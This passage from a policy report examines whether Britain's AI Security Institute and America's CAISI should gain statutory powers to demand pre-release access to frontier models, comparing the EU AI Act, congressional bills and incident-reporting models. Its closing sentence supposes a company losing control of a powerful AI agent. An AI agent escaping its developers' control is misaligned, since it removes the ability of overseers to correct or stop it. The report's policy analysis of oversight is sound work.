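| Independence | A board would decide what to test and publish | ARIA, the UK research funder | Yes |
| Power to compel | The law would penalise refusal | The European Commission, for general-purpose AI models | Only by risking a penalty |

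A founding statute can also place duties on the body itself. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI, whose evidence it wanted for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee later complained in a letter to AISI's director that AISI did not confirm until September, and then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). An Act could oblige AISI to report to Parliament every year, but that duty would not require AI companies to respond to AISI.

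Independence would matter most when AISI and its minister disagreed. An independent AISI could publish a warning like its directors' letter of November 2026 without waiting for a prime minister to ask. But it might have less influence, since officials inside the Cabinet Office can take a finding straight to the prime minister's staff. In the United States, the president's control over the executive branch makes independence harder to guarantee by statute.

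Parliament could create a power to compel AI developers without moving AISI out of the Cabinet Office. It could give that power to AISI's minister, as it did with powers over takeovers, or to a regulator that AISI advises.

Britain already pairs a technical adviser with a regulator in telecoms security. The National Cyber Security Centre gives technical advice, Ofcom enforces the security duties, and ministers can order companies to stop using a risky supplier. From 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei paid for a centre where security-cleared staff examined its equipment, and British intelligence officials later oversaw the work. The examiners found serious faults but had no power to ban the equipment. In October 2022 ministers used a 2021 Act to order 35 telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

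### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office within its own staff in January 2024. The Office has no separate legal identity, so in form it resembles AISI more than Ofcom. It differs from AISI because the EU AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission compulsory powers over developers of general-purpose models and requires it to use the Office to carry out the work.

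The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by fines, since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone parts of the Act, chiefly the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment software, but not its powers over general-purpose models.

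A case against a developer could go through five stages:

1. *Dialogue.* The AI Office can discuss its concerns with the developer before it uses any formal power.

2. *Information.* The Commission can demand documents, including the results of the developer's own safety tests. It must explain the purpose and set a deadline.

3. *Evaluation.* If the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The developer must provide access, which can extend to source code.

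4. *Measures.* The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

5. *Fine.* The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

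The Act calls most of these demands "requests". They are nevertheless requirements, because the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one.

The Commission does not approve models before release, and the developer normally does the testing. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the computing threshold, so officials may hear about the model before the public does. But the Act's main duties apply to models on the EU market, and the Office might struggle to justify demanding access to a model that the developer had never offered there. A British law that guaranteed AISI access before release would therefore provide for earlier access than the EU's does, even if AISI could not fine anyone.

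### What became of Britain's promised AI law

In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government said that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, but that it was too early. Three months later a committee of MPs said it was concerned by reports that some developers had not given AISI the early access they had promised at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed, Computer Weekly reported.

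Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its manifesto for the July 2024 election. After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but it named no AI bill.

In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the planned AI bill would turn developers' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and make AISI an arm's-length body. He expected to legislate in 2025.

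The bill never appeared. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. By June, Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle left the technology department that September.

When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and to AISI's work, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister presented the bill as a way to help the economy benefit from AI, which is a different purpose from binding the companies that build the most powerful models.

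However, on 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, in a letter that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the previous week, and instead enclosed an article he had published in the *Times*.

### What MPs proposed in November 2026

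The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The report found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. It listed the lack of statutory powers for model access separately from the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of compulsory incident reporting, and of any power to restrict or halt a release.

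Parliament could close the access gap without closing the others. Suppose an Act entitled AISI to test every powerful model for three weeks before its launch in Britain, and AISI concluded that one of them could help an amateur grow a pathogen. The developer could disagree and launch the model anyway. The committee gives a similar reason for wanting more than voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

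The MPs praise AISI's research and want to protect its voluntary relationships and its ability to attract talent, but they do not describe it as a future regulator. They argue that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. That reasoning is more consistent with a law under which AISI tests models and a minister or regulator makes the decisions than with one that lets AISI license models itself.

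The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Unlike a power to demand access, the duty would apply even if no official had asked the developer for anything. British employers have a comparable duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and a court can convict an employer that no inspector has ever visited. AISI's research could help a court decide what a careful AI developer would have done.

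In September another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). A new regulator could rely on AISI for technical advice, but it would need its own statute, staff and budget.

### How the government responded

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four "guardrails" on which he wants governments to agree:

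- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third guardrail comes close to what the committee wants, but Burnham did not propose to enforce it by law. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He hopes to turn the guardrails into an international "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

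The UK would need its own law even if it signed an international agreement. The G20 usually issues political declarations, which are not legally binding. Even a formal treaty does not change UK law until Parliament passes an Act. The House of Lords applied this rule in 1989, when creditors of the collapsed International Tin Council tried to recover its debts from the member governments. If the compact promised independent checks on developers, British officials could not require them until Parliament legislated.

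Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, soon made a more specific appeal. At the Doha Forum in early December, she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testing before release (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). "Released models cannot be recalled," she said (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). This is plainly true of open-weight models. A developer can switch off a closed model that runs on its own servers, but can't undo the harm that users have already done with it. MI6 has no authority over what companies release, so Metreweli's appeal was a request.

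On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models independently before release. He thought it would be counter-productive and that no single country could pass such a law alone. He told the BBC that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

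Reynolds pointed out that Britain already oversees AI through sector regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). That helps when a hospital or bank misuses a model, but it does not address the committee's complaint about access, because none of those regulators can demand an unreleased model for general safety tests.

Burnham's and Reynolds's positions do not necessarily conflict, because a government can want independent experts to check developers and still prefer to do this by consent, or to wait for other countries. But Reynolds's answer differs greatly from the manifesto on which the same party won office in 2024, and it makes a British testing law unlikely soon. The government's formal reply to the committee is due around the middle of January 2027.

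### Bills in Congress

American bills would either secure the testing centre's place inside NIST or compel developers to submit to tests run by a different department.

In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to put the centre into statute, and the House Science Committee approved another that September. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Two newer bills revive the idea: Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June 2026, and H.R. 8516. They would establish CAISSI in law and give it a list of tasks, but testing would still depend on agreements with developers.

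The strongest testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy rather than NIST. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and are used to handling classified work. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part in the programme and, when asked, hand over material that could include code, training data and model weights.

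A developer that did not participate could not lawfully deploy its model in interstate or foreign commerce. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would therefore let the department demand access and indirectly stop a release, although it would not require the department to certify each model as safe. Within a year, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

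The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. Senator Blackburn's 2026 draft uses the same section headings and much the same scheme, again with the Department of Energy in charge. CAISI could lend its methods and staff to the programme, but the Secretary of Energy would hold the power to demand a model.

Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, because the current Congress ends that day. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

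The Constitution also limits how Congress could write such a law. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand and made refusal a crime, because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. NIST's procedure for investigating building failures already meets this concern, because a court decides whether to enforce a subpoena. Congress could use the same procedure for AI.

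Fines may also require a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could not impose penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. A developer facing fines of $1 million a day would probably demand a jury too. The government might reply that the ruling doesn't apply, because a duty to submit to safety tests has no equivalent in common law. Congress could avoid the argument by sending penalty cases to an ordinary court from the start.

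### Can one country bind foreign developers?

Companies based in the United States and China build most of the advanced models that people in Britain use. The Commons committee says these companies are beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach". Reynolds said that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules.

Byrne replies that Parliament can set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. The law treats foreign medicines, cars and toys this way. The EU AI Act similarly covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It generally requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU for officials to deal with.

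The reply is persuasive for the largest American developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a British court would have people to summon and assets to seize. The reply is weaker for a Chinese company that publishes an open-weight model and has no British office, because a British order to supply the model before its release would be very hard to enforce.

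CAISI would have an easier task because most of the leading developers are American, but it would face the same difficulty as AISI with foreign companies such as Z.ai.

American export restrictions are a further problem for Britain because Parliament could not lift them. If British law required a developer to share a model and American law banned sharing it, the developer would almost certainly obey the American ban and keep the model out of Britain. So a British access law would be least reliable for the models the US government considers most dangerous.

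### Would developers withhold their models?

The best available figures on withholding are those Smith cited against the cyber bill, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

Britain had no law on frontier models when developers held back that 7%, so such a law cannot have been the cause. The AI Act may explain some of the four-percentage-point gap between Britain and the EU, but EU regulators also differ from Britain's in how strictly they apply data protection and competition law, and companies have blamed both areas of EU law for delays. In 2024, for instance, Meta withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images, citing the unpredictability of EU regulators.

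The percentages are also a crude measure of harm, because they count short delays and permanent refusals alike and give minor models the same weight as major ones. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in Britain and the EU less than three months later. That delay did British users little harm, but a bank could suffer badly if it went that long without the best tool for finding flaws in its software. The study also can't show much about the EU's fines, which regulators could not impose until August 2026.

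Reynolds could fairly say that the past is a poor guide, because a compulsory test before release would burden developers more than anything in force during the study. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, with about 70 million people against 450 million, so a company would lose less by leaving. The risk would depend on what the law required. Asking for documents that developers had already prepared for the EU would add little work, but a separate three-month British test would give companies a real reason to launch elsewhere first.

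AISI has more to lose than ordinary customers. It sometimes sees models that their developers have not yet offered to anyone in Britain, but a law based on sales would apply only to models that developers wanted to sell there. According to Constantin, the *Guardian* reported that officials fear a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American tools. That access produces useful warnings, such as AISI's recent finding that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

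Avoiding legislation does not guarantee that access either. In a report of 7 July 2026, the Commons science committee cited American restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Two months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Britain had passed no AI testing law that could have provoked the restrictions or the launch.

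One response is to make AISI less dependent on early access. Writing in a personal capacity, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute can prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading developers. It could do more work on models already in use, which it can obtain without relying on developers' goodwill. A developer's refusal to give early access would then do less damage, but this work would not help anyone find a dangerous flaw before launch.

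### Would developers tell an enforcer less?

A developer that shares an embarrassing test result with AISI today risks criticism. If AISI could fine developers, the same result might become evidence against the company, and its lawyers would review every document before sharing it. Companies might still hand over what the law required but stop volunteering the informal explanations that help testers find weak points.

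The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) met this problem in the 1970s, when it wanted pilots to report near misses but pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally does not use a report against the person who sent it, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

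A body can also have the power to demand information without the power to punish anyone for what it learns. In 2017 the health department set up a branch to investigate patient safety in the English health service. Like AISI, the branch had no statute of its own. The Health and Care Act 2022 turned it into an independent body that can enter premises and demand documents and interviews. Obstructing it is an offence. The Act also bars it from passing on most of what it collects, so that a nurse can admit a mistake without handing evidence to an employer or the police.

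That Act gave the body a statutory basis, independence and powers of compulsion, which is roughly what Kyle had in mind for AISI in 2024. But in 2025 ministers announced that they would merge the body into the health service's main regulator, although they needed new legislation to do so.

Parliament could create a similar arrangement for AISI, and Congress could create one for CAISI. The testers would have a right to see models and test results, but a separate authority would have to gather its own evidence before imposing a fine. This protection for companies would need an exception for urgent danger, because otherwise testers who learned that a company had lost control of a powerful agent might be unable to tell the people with the power to stop it.
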